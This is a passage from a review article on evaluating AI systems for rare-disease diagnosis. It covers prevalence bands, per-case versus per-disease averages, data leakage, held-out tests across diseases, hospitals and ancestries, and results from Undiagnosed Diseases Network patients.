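This seems to conflict with the DeepRare results. When DeepRare also received genetic data, it ranked the right disease first for 69.1% of 168 patients, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser. But DeepRare is a language model with tools, while Reese and colleagues tested language models alone. The patients also differed, and 168 is a small sample. If the two results were independent, the 95% interval for the 13-point difference would be about 3 to 23 points.

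There are two reasons to be careful with the finding that Exomiser is better. First, the models were old by the time the article appeared in February 2026. They include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o1-preview, the newest OpenAI model tested, which dates from September 2024. Their makers have since replaced all three. The meta-analysis also relies on older models, with 11 of its 19 results coming from GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Second, Exomiser's disease descriptions and the Phenopacket Store's patient records come partly from the same publications and experts.

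### Recall by prevalence band

The test sets differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of rarity. A better design divides the patients within one set by how common their diseases are. For *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) drew 2,000 patients at random from the later, larger version of the Phenopacket Store and looked up each disease in Orphanet.

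They used two main prevalence bands. The less rare band covers diseases that affect at least 10 people per million, and the band they call ultra-rare covers diseases that affect fewer. Ultra-rare usually means fewer than one person per million, so their ultra-rare figures include diseases that most other studies would simply call rare. They put diseases without a documented prevalence, more than half of the 780 in the set, in a separate group.

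Every system received the same phenotype terms. Small open models, which a hospital could run on its own computers, did badly in the lower band.

| System | At least 10 per million | Fewer than 10 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 7.2–40.6% | 0.7–4.6% |
| Five medical models | 35.6–46.9% | 3.6–7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
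| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Phenotype retriever | 31.4% | 25.6% |
| Exomiser, without DNA data | 21.2% | 13.3% |

Six of the eight small models reached between 36% and 41% on the less rare diseases, so a test of only those diseases would have hidden almost all of their weakness. The larger DeepSeek models scored about the same or somewhat better on the less rare diseases, but at least three times as high on the rarer ones. Medical training helped less than size, and the best of the five medical models reached 7.6% on the rarer diseases.

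The DeepSeek figure with reasoning switched on somewhat overstates the model's performance, because it answered for only 849 of the 939 patients in the lower band, and the patients without an answer were harder. On the patients that both versions answered, reasoning added 1.9 points, half the gain shown in the table.

The phenotype retriever, a simple program that Jiang and colleagues wrote, scores all 8,553 diseases in its reference data by how many of the patient's phenotype terms they share, giving more weight to terms that few diseases have. It scored higher than every language model in the lower band, although its lead over the three DeepSeek configurations could be due to chance. So the signs in the patients' records were informative enough to find many of these diseases, but the small models failed to use them.

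Exomiser's scores here are far below the 35.5% that Reese and colleagues found on an earlier version of the same collection. Jiang and colleagues counted Exomiser as correct only if it ranked the right gene first out of about 20,000, while Reese and colleagues accepted the right disease or its parent. The mix of patients had also changed. Changes in the scoring rule and the cases can therefore greatly lower the same program's score.

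The table divides the results more finely, which shows why the width of the lower band matters. It covers Qwen2.5-VL-32B, one of the better small models, and the phenotype retriever.

| Prevalence | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Phenotype retriever |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 90 per million | 45.8% | 34.0% |
| 1 to 9 per million | 18.2% | 26.7% |
| Fewer than 1 per million | 0.4% | 25.2% |

Under the usual definition of ultra-rare, the model was right for about three of 703 patients. The combined 4.3% figure for the lower band comes almost entirely from diseases that affect one to nine people per million.

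### Averaging per case and per disease

All of these percentages are per-case averages, in which every patient counts equally. A per-disease average is the mean of the scores for each disease, so every disease counts equally. Suppose a test has 90 patients with one well-known disease and ten patients who each have a different obscure one. A system that gets 63 of the 90 right and none of the ten has a per-case Recall@1 of 63%. Its per-disease Recall@1 is only about 6%, because it scores 70% on one disease and 0% on the other ten.

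The less rare band in the Phenopacket Store is uneven in this way. It has 1,167 patients but only 81 diseases, and five of those diseases account for 60% of the patients. One of the five, neurofibromatosis type 1, an inherited disease that causes tumours on nerves, accounts for 405 patients. When Jiang and colleagues averaged per disease, the small models' Recall@1 in this band fell from around 40% to around 10%. In the rarer band, which no single disease dominates, Recall@1 stayed low at 1.3% to 4.9%.

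The small models were therefore between 2 and 6 times as accurate on the less rare diseases as on the rarer ones when measured per disease, compared with roughly 9 to 25 times when measured per case. Accuracy still declines with rarity, but much of the larger per-case gap comes from a few well-known diseases. The phenotype retriever's per-disease score instead rose from 12.7% in the less rare band to 23.3% in the rarer one.

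Which average to use depends on the purpose. A per-case average estimates how often a system will be right for the next patient, if the test set has the same mix of diseases as the clinic. The Phenopacket Store has 405 patients with neurofibromatosis type 1 because somebody entered that many published cases, so a clinic may see a different proportion. A per-disease average weights every disease equally, whether it has one test patient or hundreds, so it shows how a system does on a typical disease from the list. Reporting both lets readers see when a few diseases dominate the per-case average.

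Rare diseases also tend to have fewer articles about them, so a model may do badly on a rare disease because its training data contained little about it. Prevalence would then matter only indirectly. Jiang and colleagues couldn't measure how much the training data contained about each disease, so they used the number of patients with that disease in the Phenopacket Store as a stand-in. When they compared diseases with equal numbers of patients, 95% of the per-disease gap remained. A second check, which paired each less rare disease with a rarer one that had a similar number of patients, gave a similar result but had only 13 usable pairs.

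By contrast, RareArena, another benchmark of rare-disease patients, found that performance did not decline as diseases became rarer, and linked it instead to how often PubMed articles mention a disease. Jiang and colleagues point out that RareArena's patients come from published case reports, which were probably in the models' training data, so even its very rare diseases have something written about them. They accept that neither study separates rarity from the amount of published text. Whichever explanation is right, a hospital can't expect a model to do well on a disease that is both rare and little described.

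Jiang and colleagues also ran the phenotype retriever on patients from three RareBench groups, using only diseases in their lower band. It was right for 19.8% of 177 RAMEDIS patients, 53.8% of 39 MME patients and none of the 27 patients in HMS, the German group. Three of the HMS patients had diseases with no recorded signs in the retriever's reference data, so it could not have found them, but it also missed the other 24. Its accuracy within the same band therefore ranged from 0 to 54% depending on who collected the patients.

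### Data leakage

Nguyen and colleagues flagged possible data leakage in 18 of their 19 results. The rating means they couldn't rule leakage out, and they didn't measure how much it raised any score. The exception was the study that used MAC Medline, whose case reports date from after 2022. Unaided models scored lowest or nearly lowest on that set. This is consistent with leakage raising scores on the other sets, but the low scores could also be due to the set having only one case per disease.

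Leakage can affect a test in several ways. The case report behind a test patient may have been in a language model's training data, and the model may recall the diagnosis instead of working it out. Outsiders can rarely check this because the companies that build the models don't publish their training data.

A system that looks things up can also find the answer during the test. DeepRare has a database of 67,795 solved cases. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepRare's Recall@1 on the LIRICAL patients was 39.5% without the database and between 51.6% and 56.0% with it. Some of that gain is what a doctor would want, since the database is meant to find similar patients. But the LIRICAL patients come from published reports, and if the database includes those reports or others about the same families,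 part of the gain would disappear with new patients.

Leakage can also raise the older programs' scores. Jiang and colleagues found that for 60.6% of the patients in their lower band, the publication behind the patient's record was also a source for the stored description of the disease. When they removed the signs that only the patient's own publication supported, the phenotype retriever's Recall@1 in that band fell from 49.4% to 25.6%, the figure in the table above. When they removed every sign that the patient's publication mentioned, even if other articles also supported it, Recall@1 fell to 5.2%.

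The stricter rule discards too much, including well-established knowledge about the disease. Jiang and colleagues treat 5.2% and 25.6% as the ends of a plausible range, and the result of 23.0% for the three outside groups combined suggests that the true figure is nearer 25.6%. But a single curator's account created 98.7% of the patient records and contributed about 21,800 entries to the disease descriptions, so both reflect one person's habits and judgments, and no check based on publications can remove that influence.

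This weakens the case for the older tools over large language models. Jiang and colleagues also looked separately at patients whose matching signs had no support from the patient's own publication. The retriever was right for 9.7% of them, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning for 19.3%. The retriever's lead therefore seems to depend on material it shares with the test. The comparison is imperfect, though, because these patients' diseases also have thinner descriptions, and nobody removed the case reports from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training data. Exomiser's 13.3% could also be too high, because Jiang and colleagues didn't correct it for shared material.

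The patient records can also reveal the diagnosis. A phenopacket includes the genetic variant that causes the disease, so researchers have to remove it before testing a system on symptoms alone. The summaries in PMC-Patients can name the disease. *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition* reports tests on 8,601 rare-disease patients from that collection and warns that some of them already had a diagnosis. Earlier researchers, including DeepRare's developers, used a language model to rewrite such summaries without the diagnosis. Rewriting can change the clinical meaning, so the newer study kept the original text and described the task as identifying a disease rather than diagnosing it early.

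The team compared its own method with GPT-5. The method matches patients to descriptions of 1,320 diseases that language models wrote in advance. On the PMC-Patients summaries, GPT-5 had slightly higher Recall@1. On 674 patients from five other sets, whose descriptions were lists of phenotype terms turned into text, the team's method had more than twice GPT-5's Recall@1. An older program called PhenoBrain also beat GPT-5 on these patients. The researchers suggest that the published summaries may have been in GPT-5's training data, and that GPT-5 has had less exposure to bare lists of signs. Pooled results would mostly reflect PMC-Patients, which supplied 93% of the patients.

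### Stronger models from 2026

Newer models score higher when the descriptions are detailed. On 8,567 cases in *RareLens* (2026), GPT-5 ranked the right disease first for 57.1% of patients using information from their first visit, and the specialised model RareDiagnosis did so for 65.5%. With information from later visits, the scores rose to 81.0% and 88.4%. The extra information raised scores more than the choice of model did, so a benchmark that includes late test results will overstate how well a system performs when a patient first arrives.

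Progress has been slower on phenotype terms alone. Nguyen, who also led the meta-analysis, and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on the LIRICAL patients and on 873 patients from the Phenopacket Store. Without external sources, GPT-5.4 had a Recall@1 of 35.1% on the first set and 22.9% on the second, so a year and a half of model improvements had not closed the gap between the two sets. The second score is almost the same as o1-preview's 23.6% on 5,213 patients, although the two teams used different patients and scoring rules.

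Giving the model tools did close the gap between the two test sets. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues built liteOdyssey, a written procedure for working through a rare-disease case with a language model, including which public databases to consult. The model forms a first impression from the most specific signs, lists candidate genes, gathers evidence for and against each disease, and then compares its leading candidate with rarer diseases that might fit better. Clinicians and a second model refined the procedure on 50 of the LIRICAL patients. With it, GPT-5.4 reached 58.6% on the LIRICAL patients and 59.6% on the Phenopacket Store.

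The procedure also worked with other models. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 57.6% on the LIRICAL patients. Qwen3.6-35B, a much smaller open model, reached 57.2% on the Phenopacket Store but only 40.3% on the LIRICAL patients, and it sometimes got stuck in a loop and didn't finish. The gain was nearly as large on diseases not used to develop the procedure.

The largest improvement came on diseases that the team could not link to Orphanet, many of them probably new or poorly catalogued, where GPT-5.4's Recall@1 rose from 10.7% to 60.7%. Looking things up may help most with the rarest diseases, since a model is unlikely to remember a disease that hardly anyone has written about. But leakage through the databases may also be greatest for these diseases. Jiang and colleagues found that, among patients whose diseases had no documented prevalence, 89.9% had a publication that was also a source for the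 disease's stored description. Removing the signs supported only by that publication cut their retriever's score on this group from 67.5% to 18.0%. If liteOdyssey's tools draw on the same descriptions, some of its 50-point gain comes from finding the test patient's own case report, which a doctor with a new patient could not count on.

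## Experiments with diseases, hospitals and ancestries missing from training

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a language model's training data included information about the patients in a test, but researchers who train a system themselves can choose what to leave out. In a held-out experiment, they remove from the training data every patient with certain diseases, from certain hospitals or of certain ancestries, then test the system on those patients. If the held-out patients are otherwise no harder to diagnose, any drop in the score shows how much the system depends on having similar cases in its training data.

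Most studies use a random split, which assigns patients to training or testing by chance. Suppose a collection has ten patients with a particular disease and 5% of all patients go into the test set. If one of the ten lands there, the disease will be new to the system only if the other nine do too, and the chance of that is about one in 500 billion. A random split therefore tests whether a system can recognise a familiar disease in a new patient, usually from a familiar hospital.

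The choice of patients can hide the problem in the same way. *Face2Gene* is a program that suggests genetic syndromes from a photograph of the patient's face. *First Italian experience using the automated craniofacial gestalt analysis* tested it on 19 children, all white, and included only children whose syndrome the program already had a model for. Even a perfect score would not have shown how well the program works for other syndromes or ancestries.

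### Diseases missing from training

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Integrated Knowledge Transfer to Large Language Models through Preference Optimization*, tested a training method called MINT on diseases inside and outside the training data. They trained Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model, in three steps, using 6,522 examples from the GestaltMatcher Database, which holds photographs and clinical details of people with rare genetic disorders.

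1. A separate model, which had learned from photographs as well as text, ranked about 528 diseases for each patient by how likely they were.
2. Its ten most likely diseases became a "chosen" list, with the true diagnosis moved to the top. Its ten least likely became a "rejected" list.
3. The language model, which read only the patient's age, sex, ethnicity and symptoms, learned to prefer the chosen list to the rejected one.

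The third step uses odds. If the model gives a list probability P, the odds of that list are P/(1 − P). Dividing the odds of the chosen list by the odds of the rejected list gives a ratio R, and part of the training reduces the penalty

log(1 + 1/R).

If the model gives the chosen list a probability of 0.2 and the rejected list 0.1, R is 2.25 and the penalty is 0.37. If training changes these probabilities to 0.4 and 0.05, R rises to 12.7 and the penalty falls to 0.08. The rest of the training rewards the model for writing out the chosen list. Neither part teaches the model anything about diseases missing from every patient's list.

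On 386 test examples from the same database, MINT put the right disease among its first ten suggestions 53.0% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the model before training. Wang and colleagues then tested it on 5,980 synthetic clinical notes made from phenopackets. Of these, 1,638 covered 72 diseases in the training data, and 4,342 covered 396 diseases missing from it. The table shows Recall@1.

| Version of the model | 72 diseases in training | 396 diseases not in training |
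|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| With retrieval, no training | 26.5% | 13.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MINT | 47.6% | 7.0% |

The untrained model did better on the 396 new diseases than on the 72 familiar ones, so the new diseases were not inherently harder for it. The 41-point gap in MINT's scores must therefore come mostly from the training, which made the model worse at the new diseases. A likely reason, according to Wang and colleagues, is that 377 of the new diseases never appeared on a chosen or rejected list, so the training mainly pushed the model towards the diseases it did cover.

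Someone choosing by overall score would pick MINT, although it was about half as accurate as retrieval on the 73% of notes that concerned new diseases. Wang and colleagues report a Recall@1 across all the notes of 20.2% for MINT and 17.6% for retrieval. The scores for the two groups of notes imply a MINT figure closer to 18%, which is still higher than retrieval's.

"Not in training" here refers only to the training that Wang and colleagues did. Llama's earlier training data probably covered many of the 396 diseases, since the model named some of them correctly without help. A disease missing from that data too would probably be even harder for it to name.

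Training a model on a wider range of diseases can help it with diseases for which it has no real cases. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained RaDaR, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 synthetic ones. Language models wrote the synthetic cases as stories of invented patients, based on the signs that Orphanet and the Human Phenotype Ontology list for each disease.

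The test set took up to three published cases of each disease, so diseases with three or fewer had no real cases left for training. To measure what the synthetic cases added, Chen and colleagues trained a smaller model with and without them. Their main measure was Recall@5. The synthetic cases raised accuracy by 7.3 points for the diseases with the least real data. A model trained only on synthetic cases scored 39.1% overall, about the same as the 37.6% for one trained only on real cases.

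Accuracy kept rising with more synthetic cases, but by less and less. Between 1 and 30 cases per disease, it grew roughly in proportion to n^0.082, where n is the amount of synthetic data. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 6% of its previous value, for example from 37% to 39%. On hospital records, the gain from doubling was about 4%.

The synthetic cases also left most of the rarest diseases without any training case. Real cases covered 3.5% of diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, and adding synthetic cases raised this to 32.8%.

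### When looking things up helps

A retrieval system can suggest a disease that was missing from its training because it looks up the disease's description when a doctor enters a query. This works only if such a description exists, it resembles the description of the patient, and the model can use it.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the retriever searched the Human Phenotype Ontology and OMIM, a catalogue of genetic disorders. Retrieval was the most accurate method for the new diseases, but it beat the untrained model by only 2.5 points, whereas it added 23 points on the 72 familiar diseases.

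A more structured search gave a larger gain. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built RareSeek-R1, a language model for rare diseases, and a knowledge graph for it to consult. The graph links genetic variants, genes, signs and diseases, using data from catalogues such as OMIM and Orphanet. Given only phenotype terms from 5,213 patients in the Phenopacket Store, RareSeek-R1 ranked the correct diagnosis first (Recall@1) for 21.0% of patients without the graph and 41.4% with it. Some of that gain may be leakage, because the catalogues and the patient records share sources.

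Retrieval fails when there is no description of a disease to find. RaDaR's training data covered 5,877 diseases, but Chen and colleagues left out nearly 2,000 others because nobody had recorded which signs go with them. A retriever that searched the catalogues they used would find nothing useful about those diseases. Deep-DxSearch's disease profiles cover only 38.7% of Orphanet's codes, so the system has to rely on patient records and published articles for the rest.

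A model may learn about a disease with no catalogue entry from a case report. Chen and colleagues found that their smaller model also improved on diseases for which they could not generate synthetic cases, though it remained less accurate on them than on the others. Training on many diseases may teach a general way of working through a difficult case, but Chen and colleagues could not rule out that the model had read reports about those diseases before they trained it.

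### Hospitals missing from training

RareSeek-R1's Recall@1 was 68.4% on records from the institutions that supplied its training data, and Yang and colleagues found it was 71.9% on records from hospitals that had contributed nothing to its training. On RareBench, the public collection of rare-disease patients, the model scored 39.2%. Nguyen and colleagues contrast the 68.4% and 39.2% in their meta-analysis, and those two figures alone would suggest that the model works only at its own hospitals.

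| Test patients | Diseases | What the model read | Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,306 from the training institutions | 75 | Full records | 68.4% |
| The same 4,306 | 75 | Phenotype terms only | 19.2% |
| 283 from other hospitals | 21 | Full records | 71.9% |
| 147 from one of the training hospitals | 109 | Full records | 31.2% |
| 1,197 from RareBench | About 400 | Phenotype terms only | 39.2% |

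The 95% interval around the 71.9% runs from about 67% to 77%, so the new hospitals did not measurably reduce accuracy. Recall@1 fell much more, by 49 points, when software converted the 4,306 records into phenotype terms, although the patients and hospitals were the same. RareBench contains only phenotype terms, which may explain much of the model's lower score there.

The mix of diseases also mattered. The model was right for fewer than a third of the 147 patients in the fourth row, even though they came from a children's hospital in Guangzhou that had supplied training data and the model had their full records. These patients had 109 different diseases, so the model could not do well by recognising only a few. All of them had also had their genes sequenced, which doctors often order when a diagnosis is hard to make.

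GPT-5 is a useful comparison because Yang and colleagues did not train it on any hospital's records. It scored 57.8% on the 283 patients from other hospitals and 35.3% on RareBench, a drop of 22 points, while RareSeek-R1 dropped 33. Much of RareSeek-R1's drop is probably because RareBench is harder. The other 10 points or so may be an advantage on hospital records that did not carry over to RareBench.

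The 283 patients were only a weak test of RareSeek-R1 in a new setting. Their hospitals belonged to the same health-data network in the Chinese city of Tianjin as some of the training hospitals, and the patients had only 21 diseases among them. The patients in the training records were under four years old on average. The result gives little evidence of how RareSeek-R1 would perform on adults or in another country.

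Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning*, trained Deep-DxSearch, a system that learns by trial and reward when to consult disease profiles, 155,442 patient records and the medical literature before giving a diagnosis. They divided five collections of cases between training and testing and used two others only for testing: Mendeley, with 757 cases of common diseases, and Xinhua-Rare, with 798 rare-disease cases from a hospital in Shanghai.

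On common diseases, Recall@1 was 42.2% on the familiar sources and 52.7% on Mendeley. The higher score suggests that Mendeley is an easier test. It is a tidy table of diseases and symptoms, while the familiar sources include discharge summaries and online consultations. On rare diseases, Recall@1 was 52.5% on the familiar sources and 46.3% on Xinhua-Rare. Xinhua-Rare consists of real hospital records, but its diseases also differ from those in the familiar rare-disease sources, so either the records or the diseases could explain the six-point drop.

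Deep-DxSearch had another advantage on the familiar sources. Its database of past patients came from the same five collections, so a test patient from one of them could match a record written in the same style. It held no records from Mendeley or Xinhua-Rare. Removing the database lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on common diseases and 4.1 points on rare ones.

The gap between methods also depended on the source. Zheng and colleagues report that their system beat ordinary retrieval by 29.7 points on the familiar sources but by 9.7 points on the held-out ones. On Xinhua-Rare, it scored 46.3%, while MAC, a system in which several language models act as consulting doctors, scored 45.1%. With 798 patients, that difference could easily be due to chance.

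Ordinary fine-tuning again improved performance on familiar material but could harm it elsewhere. It raised the Recall@1 of MedGemma, a medical language model, from 16.4% to 42.3% on rare diseases in the Boston hospital records. The same kind of training lowered Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy on Xinhua-Rare from 17.5% to 9.6%. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when diseases, rather than a hospital, were missing from training. However, leaving a hospital out of training does not ensure that its diseases are left out too, because the training data may include patients with those diseases from elsewhere.

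RaDaR trained only on published and synthetic cases, so all four hospitals that tested it were new to it. The right disease was among its first five suggestions for 84.1% of patients at Xijing Hospital in Xi'an, 72.6% at Xuanwu Hospital and 66.9% at Peking Union, both in Beijing, and 48.1% at a women's and children's hospital in Singapore. The Singapore records were older, from 2015 to 2020, and that hospital treats a different group of patients, so the 36-point range cannot be attributed to the hospitals' record-keeping alone.

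At the three Chinese hospitals, replacing the full text with phenotype terms lowered RaDaR's scores by 29 to 44 points. Changing the format of the same patients' records could therefore lower accuracy by as much as the gap between the best and worst hospitals. To isolate the effect of the hospital, researchers would need to compare patients from each hospital who have the same diseases and the same kind of record.

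### How the face-matching systems search

Many genetic syndromes affect the shape of the face, and some specialists can recognise a syndrome from a patient's appearance. Face2Gene, software from the American company FDNA, is designed to do the same. A doctor uploads a photograph, and the software finds landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, divides the face into regions and compares them with patterns learned in training. According to *The Approach to a Child with Dysmorphic Features*, it then lists 30 syndromes in order of likelihood, and the doctor can add other signs to refine the list.

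The network behind this approach, DeepGestalt, is a classifier with one output for each syndrome in its training data, up to 216. As Hsieh, Bar-Haim and colleagues (2020) explained in *GestaltMatch*, such a network can't identify a syndrome that was not in its training set. GestaltMatcher, which some of the same researchers developed, avoids this limit by searching for similar faces.

1. The developers train a network to name syndromes, using those with at least seven patients.
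2. They remove its last layer, so that it turns a photograph into a list of 512 numbers instead of a name.
3. They convert a gallery of photographs of diagnosed patients into lists of the same kind.
4. For a new patient, the program ranks the gallery photographs by how close their lists are to the patient's.

The program measures closeness by cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) is 0.04 from (4, 3) and 1 from (4, −3).

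GestaltMatcher can suggest a syndrome without further training once its gallery has one photograph of a patient with it. In *Validation of 3 Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping Tools (DeepGestalt, GestaltMatcher, and D-Score)*, its suggestions included ultra-rare syndromes that DeepGestalt does not support. But it cannot suggest a syndrome with no photograph in the gallery, just as a text retriever cannot find a disease with no written description.

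Noticing that a patient has some genetic disease seems easier than naming it. *Deep Learning-Based Analysis of Face Images as a Screening Tool* describes one program trained to choose among 15 syndromes and another trained only to tell patients from healthy people. The first was right 84% of the time and the second 96%. The second also picked out patients whose diseases were missing from its training. A family doctor could use a program like this to decide that a referral is worthwhile, even if it could not name the disease.

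### Ancestry

A facial feature that suggests a syndrome in one population can be ordinary in another. Upward-slanting eye openings, for example, are common in healthy Asian people, but doctors elsewhere may read them as a sign of disease. Lesmann, Hustinx and colleagues (2024), in *GestaltMatcher Database*, cite a study in which European clinicians failed to recognise unusual features in patients of African ancestry. They also report that programs trained on people of European ancestry have tended to do better with Asian patients than with African patients.

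*Objective differential diagnosis of Noonan and Williams–Beuren syndromes in diverse populations* (Porras, Summar and Linguraru, 2021) tested whether the useful features differ between populations. The program had to decide which of the two syndromes a patient had, so guessing would be right about half the time. A single model for everybody was right for 85.7% of patients. Separate models for each population were right for 93.7% of patients of African descent, 91.3% of white patients, 89.2% of Latin American patients and 87.9% of Asian patients. This suggests that the most useful features vary with ancestry. However, a separate model has fewer patients to learn from and can more easily fit chance patterns in the sample, so some of the improvement might not hold for new patients.

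Lesmann and colleagues assembled a much larger collection, with 10,980 photographs of 8,346 patients who had 581 disorders. Of the patients with known ancestry, 67% were European, 19% Asian, 7% African and 7% from other groups, although regions outside Europe have about 90% of the world's births. More than 40% of the African photographs had never been published. More than 80% of the cases of sub-Saharan ancestry came directly from doctors, so a collection built only from published reports would have included few of these patients.

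GestaltMatcher ranked the right disorder first for 62.1% of African patients' photographs, 55.5% of European ones and 53.5% of Asian ones. These scores are misleading as a comparison by ancestry because there were only 29 African photographs, compared with 523 European ones, and the European photographs covered many more disorders, including very rare ones. When Lesmann and colleagues compared only disorders found in both the African and European groups, the order changed.

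| Comparison | Shared disorders | Non-European photographs | European photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| African and European | 6 | 64.3% of 14 | 81.3% of 32 |
| Asian and European | 36 | 57.8% of 83 | 64.7% of 139 |

Both gaps could still be due to chance. The 95% interval for the first gap runs from about 12 points in favour of the African patients to 46 points in favour of the European patients. However, the comparison shows that the first set of scores reflected which disorders each group had, much as RareSeek-R1's scores reflected which diseases each hospital's patients had.

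The held-out experiment gives stronger evidence. Lesmann and colleagues trained GestaltMatcher on about 4,700 photographs of European patients, then replaced a third of the photographs with ones of patients of other ancestries and trained it again. Both training sets had the same mix of disorders, so the patients' ancestry was the main difference. They repeated the experiment five times with different random selections and tested both versions on the same photographs. The table shows Recall@1 for the European group and some of the 12 others.

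| Patients' ancestry | Photographs tested | Trained on European patients only | Trained on mixed ancestries |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | 445 | 56.2% | 52.4% |
| East Asian | 31 | 37.8% | 55.8% |
| Middle Eastern and West Asian | 30 | 36.1% | 46.8% |
| Sub-Saharan African | 18 | 28.9% | 54.2% |
| South-East Asian | 5 | 24.4% | 72.1% |
| Average of all 13 groups | 631 | 49.7% | 66.9% |

Every non-European group did better after the change. The figures for the smallest groups are very unreliable, since one more correct answer in a group of five photographs raises the score by 20 percentage points. But across all non-European photographs, about 186 in total, accuracy rose from roughly 48% to 64%.

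The average in the last row counts every ancestry group equally. If every photograph counted equally, the gain would be only about 2 points, from 54% to 56%, because 70% of the test photographs show European patients. A developer who looked only at the per-photograph average could conclude that diverse training data hardly mattered. The same problem arises when a few common diseases dominate a per-case average.

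Scores for European patients fell by 3.8 points in Lesmann and colleagues' detailed results, although they say in their summary that the improvement came without any loss for these patients. The European scores varied by about 2 points between repeats, so the true loss may be smaller. The mixed version was also trained on a third fewer European photographs. In practice, developers would add new patients to the training set instead of replacing others, which would avoid this loss.

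They also tried adding patients to the gallery without retraining the network. As they added more photographs of non-European patients, the program became more accurate for non-European patients and no less accurate for European ones. A clinic could therefore improve the search for its own population by adding photographs of patients it has already diagnosed, if they consent.

### Whether better general models will close the gaps

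General language models keep improving, so some of these gaps may close without special training data. The experiments offer some support for this. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of diseases or hospitals caused part of the problem, and general models without that fine-tuning avoid it. Llama without fine-tuning beat MINT on the 396 new diseases, and GPT-5 came within 4 points of RareSeek-R1 on RareBench. The newest general models would probably do better than GPT-5, which dates from 2025.

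The advantage of specialised training was largest for the rarest diseases. In a test that cut off each case before any decisive results, RaDaR beat the next best open model by 1.1 points on diseases that affect 1 to 5 people in 10,000, and by 6.9 points on diseases that affect about one in a million. DeepSeek-R1, one of the rival models, has 671 billion parameters to RaDaR's 32 billion, so its larger size did not make up for having less material on those diseases. But Chen and colleagues used large language models to write the synthetic cases, so better general models could also produce better training data. They did not compare RaDaR with the strongest closed models in this test.

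Giving a general model access to outside sources may help more than making it larger. Access to databases closed the gap between GPT-5.4's performance on the Phenopacket Store patients and on the LIRICAL patients. No similar result exists for ancestry. Lesmann and colleagues improved accuracy by changing whose photographs the network learned from, without changing the number of photographs. They did not test whether a more capable network trained on the original, mostly European photographs would have done as well.

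It is also hard to check whether general models have closed the gap for missing diseases, because outsiders can't remove a disease from a commercial model's training data. Researchers could instead test the model on diseases that doctors first described after its training ended. Orphanet keeps adding diseases, so such a test is possible, but researchers would have to block the model from searching the web for the new reports. They could also use unpublished hospital records, like those from Xinhua or the four hospitals that tested RaDaR.

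Even a more capable model would have little to reason from for the nearly 2,000 diseases whose signs nobody has recorded, unless it had other evidence, such as genetic test results. Among the 147 Guangzhou patients, RareSeek-R1's Recall@1 rose from 31.2% to 57.5% when the model also received a short list of suspicious variants from each patient's DNA, and to 77.0% when it could look those variants up in the knowledge graph. Yang and colleagues built that graph from published links between variants and diseases, so it can't help when nobody has yet connected the patient's variant to a disease.

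## Patients from real clinics and trials with physicians

Published case reports are easier to collect than patients whose illness several specialists have failed to diagnose. The Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a group of American hospitals, specialises in such patients. Doctors refer people to it when the usual tests have not explained their symptoms. The network began in 2014, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, one of its original members.

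### The Undiagnosed Diseases Network

liteOdyssey is the written diagnostic procedure that raised GPT-5.4's Recall@1 to nearly 60% on public test sets. In 2026, its developers tested it on 515 of the network's patients, who came from 15 sites and had 447 different diagnoses, 411 of which occurred in only one patient. The network had eventually solved every case, and its diagnoses served as the answer key. The results therefore don't show how liteOdyssey behaves with patients the network could not diagnose.

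The developers adapted the procedure on 50 patients, each with a different disease. They added a step for unusual presentations and incomplete descriptions, which are more common in this clinic than in published cases. They then tested the procedure on the other 465 patients, using GPT-5.3 on a secure system. For comparison, they gave the same model the same clinical features without the procedure or the medical databases.

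| Result for the 465 held-out patients | Model alone | With liteOdyssey |
|---|---|---|
| Right disease ranked first | 72 (15.5%) | 89 (19.1%) |
| Right disease in the first five | 110 (23.7%) | 139 (29.9%) |

Another language model scored these answers, so the developers asked physicians to check a sample. Two physicians, who did not know which system had written which list, each scored 240 lists for 120 patients, and a third settled 66 disagreements. The results were then weighted to represent all 515 patients. With liteOdyssey, 31.8% of lists included the exact diagnosis, compared with 26.6% without it, and 12.7% had nothing close to the right answer, compared with 15.9%. The improvement was small, averaging 0.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.40.

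The patients' records were probably not in the model's training data, because they are private and researchers have to apply for access to the de-identified version. However, the network's doctors may have published reports about some of the patients, and these could have been in the training data or turned up in liteOdyssey's PubMed search. Ten diseases appear in both groups of patients, since the 50 development patients had 50 diseases, the 465 others had 407, and the two groups together had 447.

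### Why one patient per disease is not enough

Of the network's 447 diseases, 411 had only one patient each. A system that diagnosed that patient correctly could still have a true failure rate of up to 95% on the disease, and one that made a mistake could have an equally high success rate. The most common diagnosis was ReNU syndrome, a genetic disorder of brain development, with 25 patients. Even there, a system that was right for about half the patients would have a 95% interval for its accuracy of roughly 30% to 70%. The other 35 diseases with more than one patient had 79 patients in total, an average of just over two each.

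Pooling the diseases gives a much more precise answer to a broader question. For a success rate p measured on n patients, the 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

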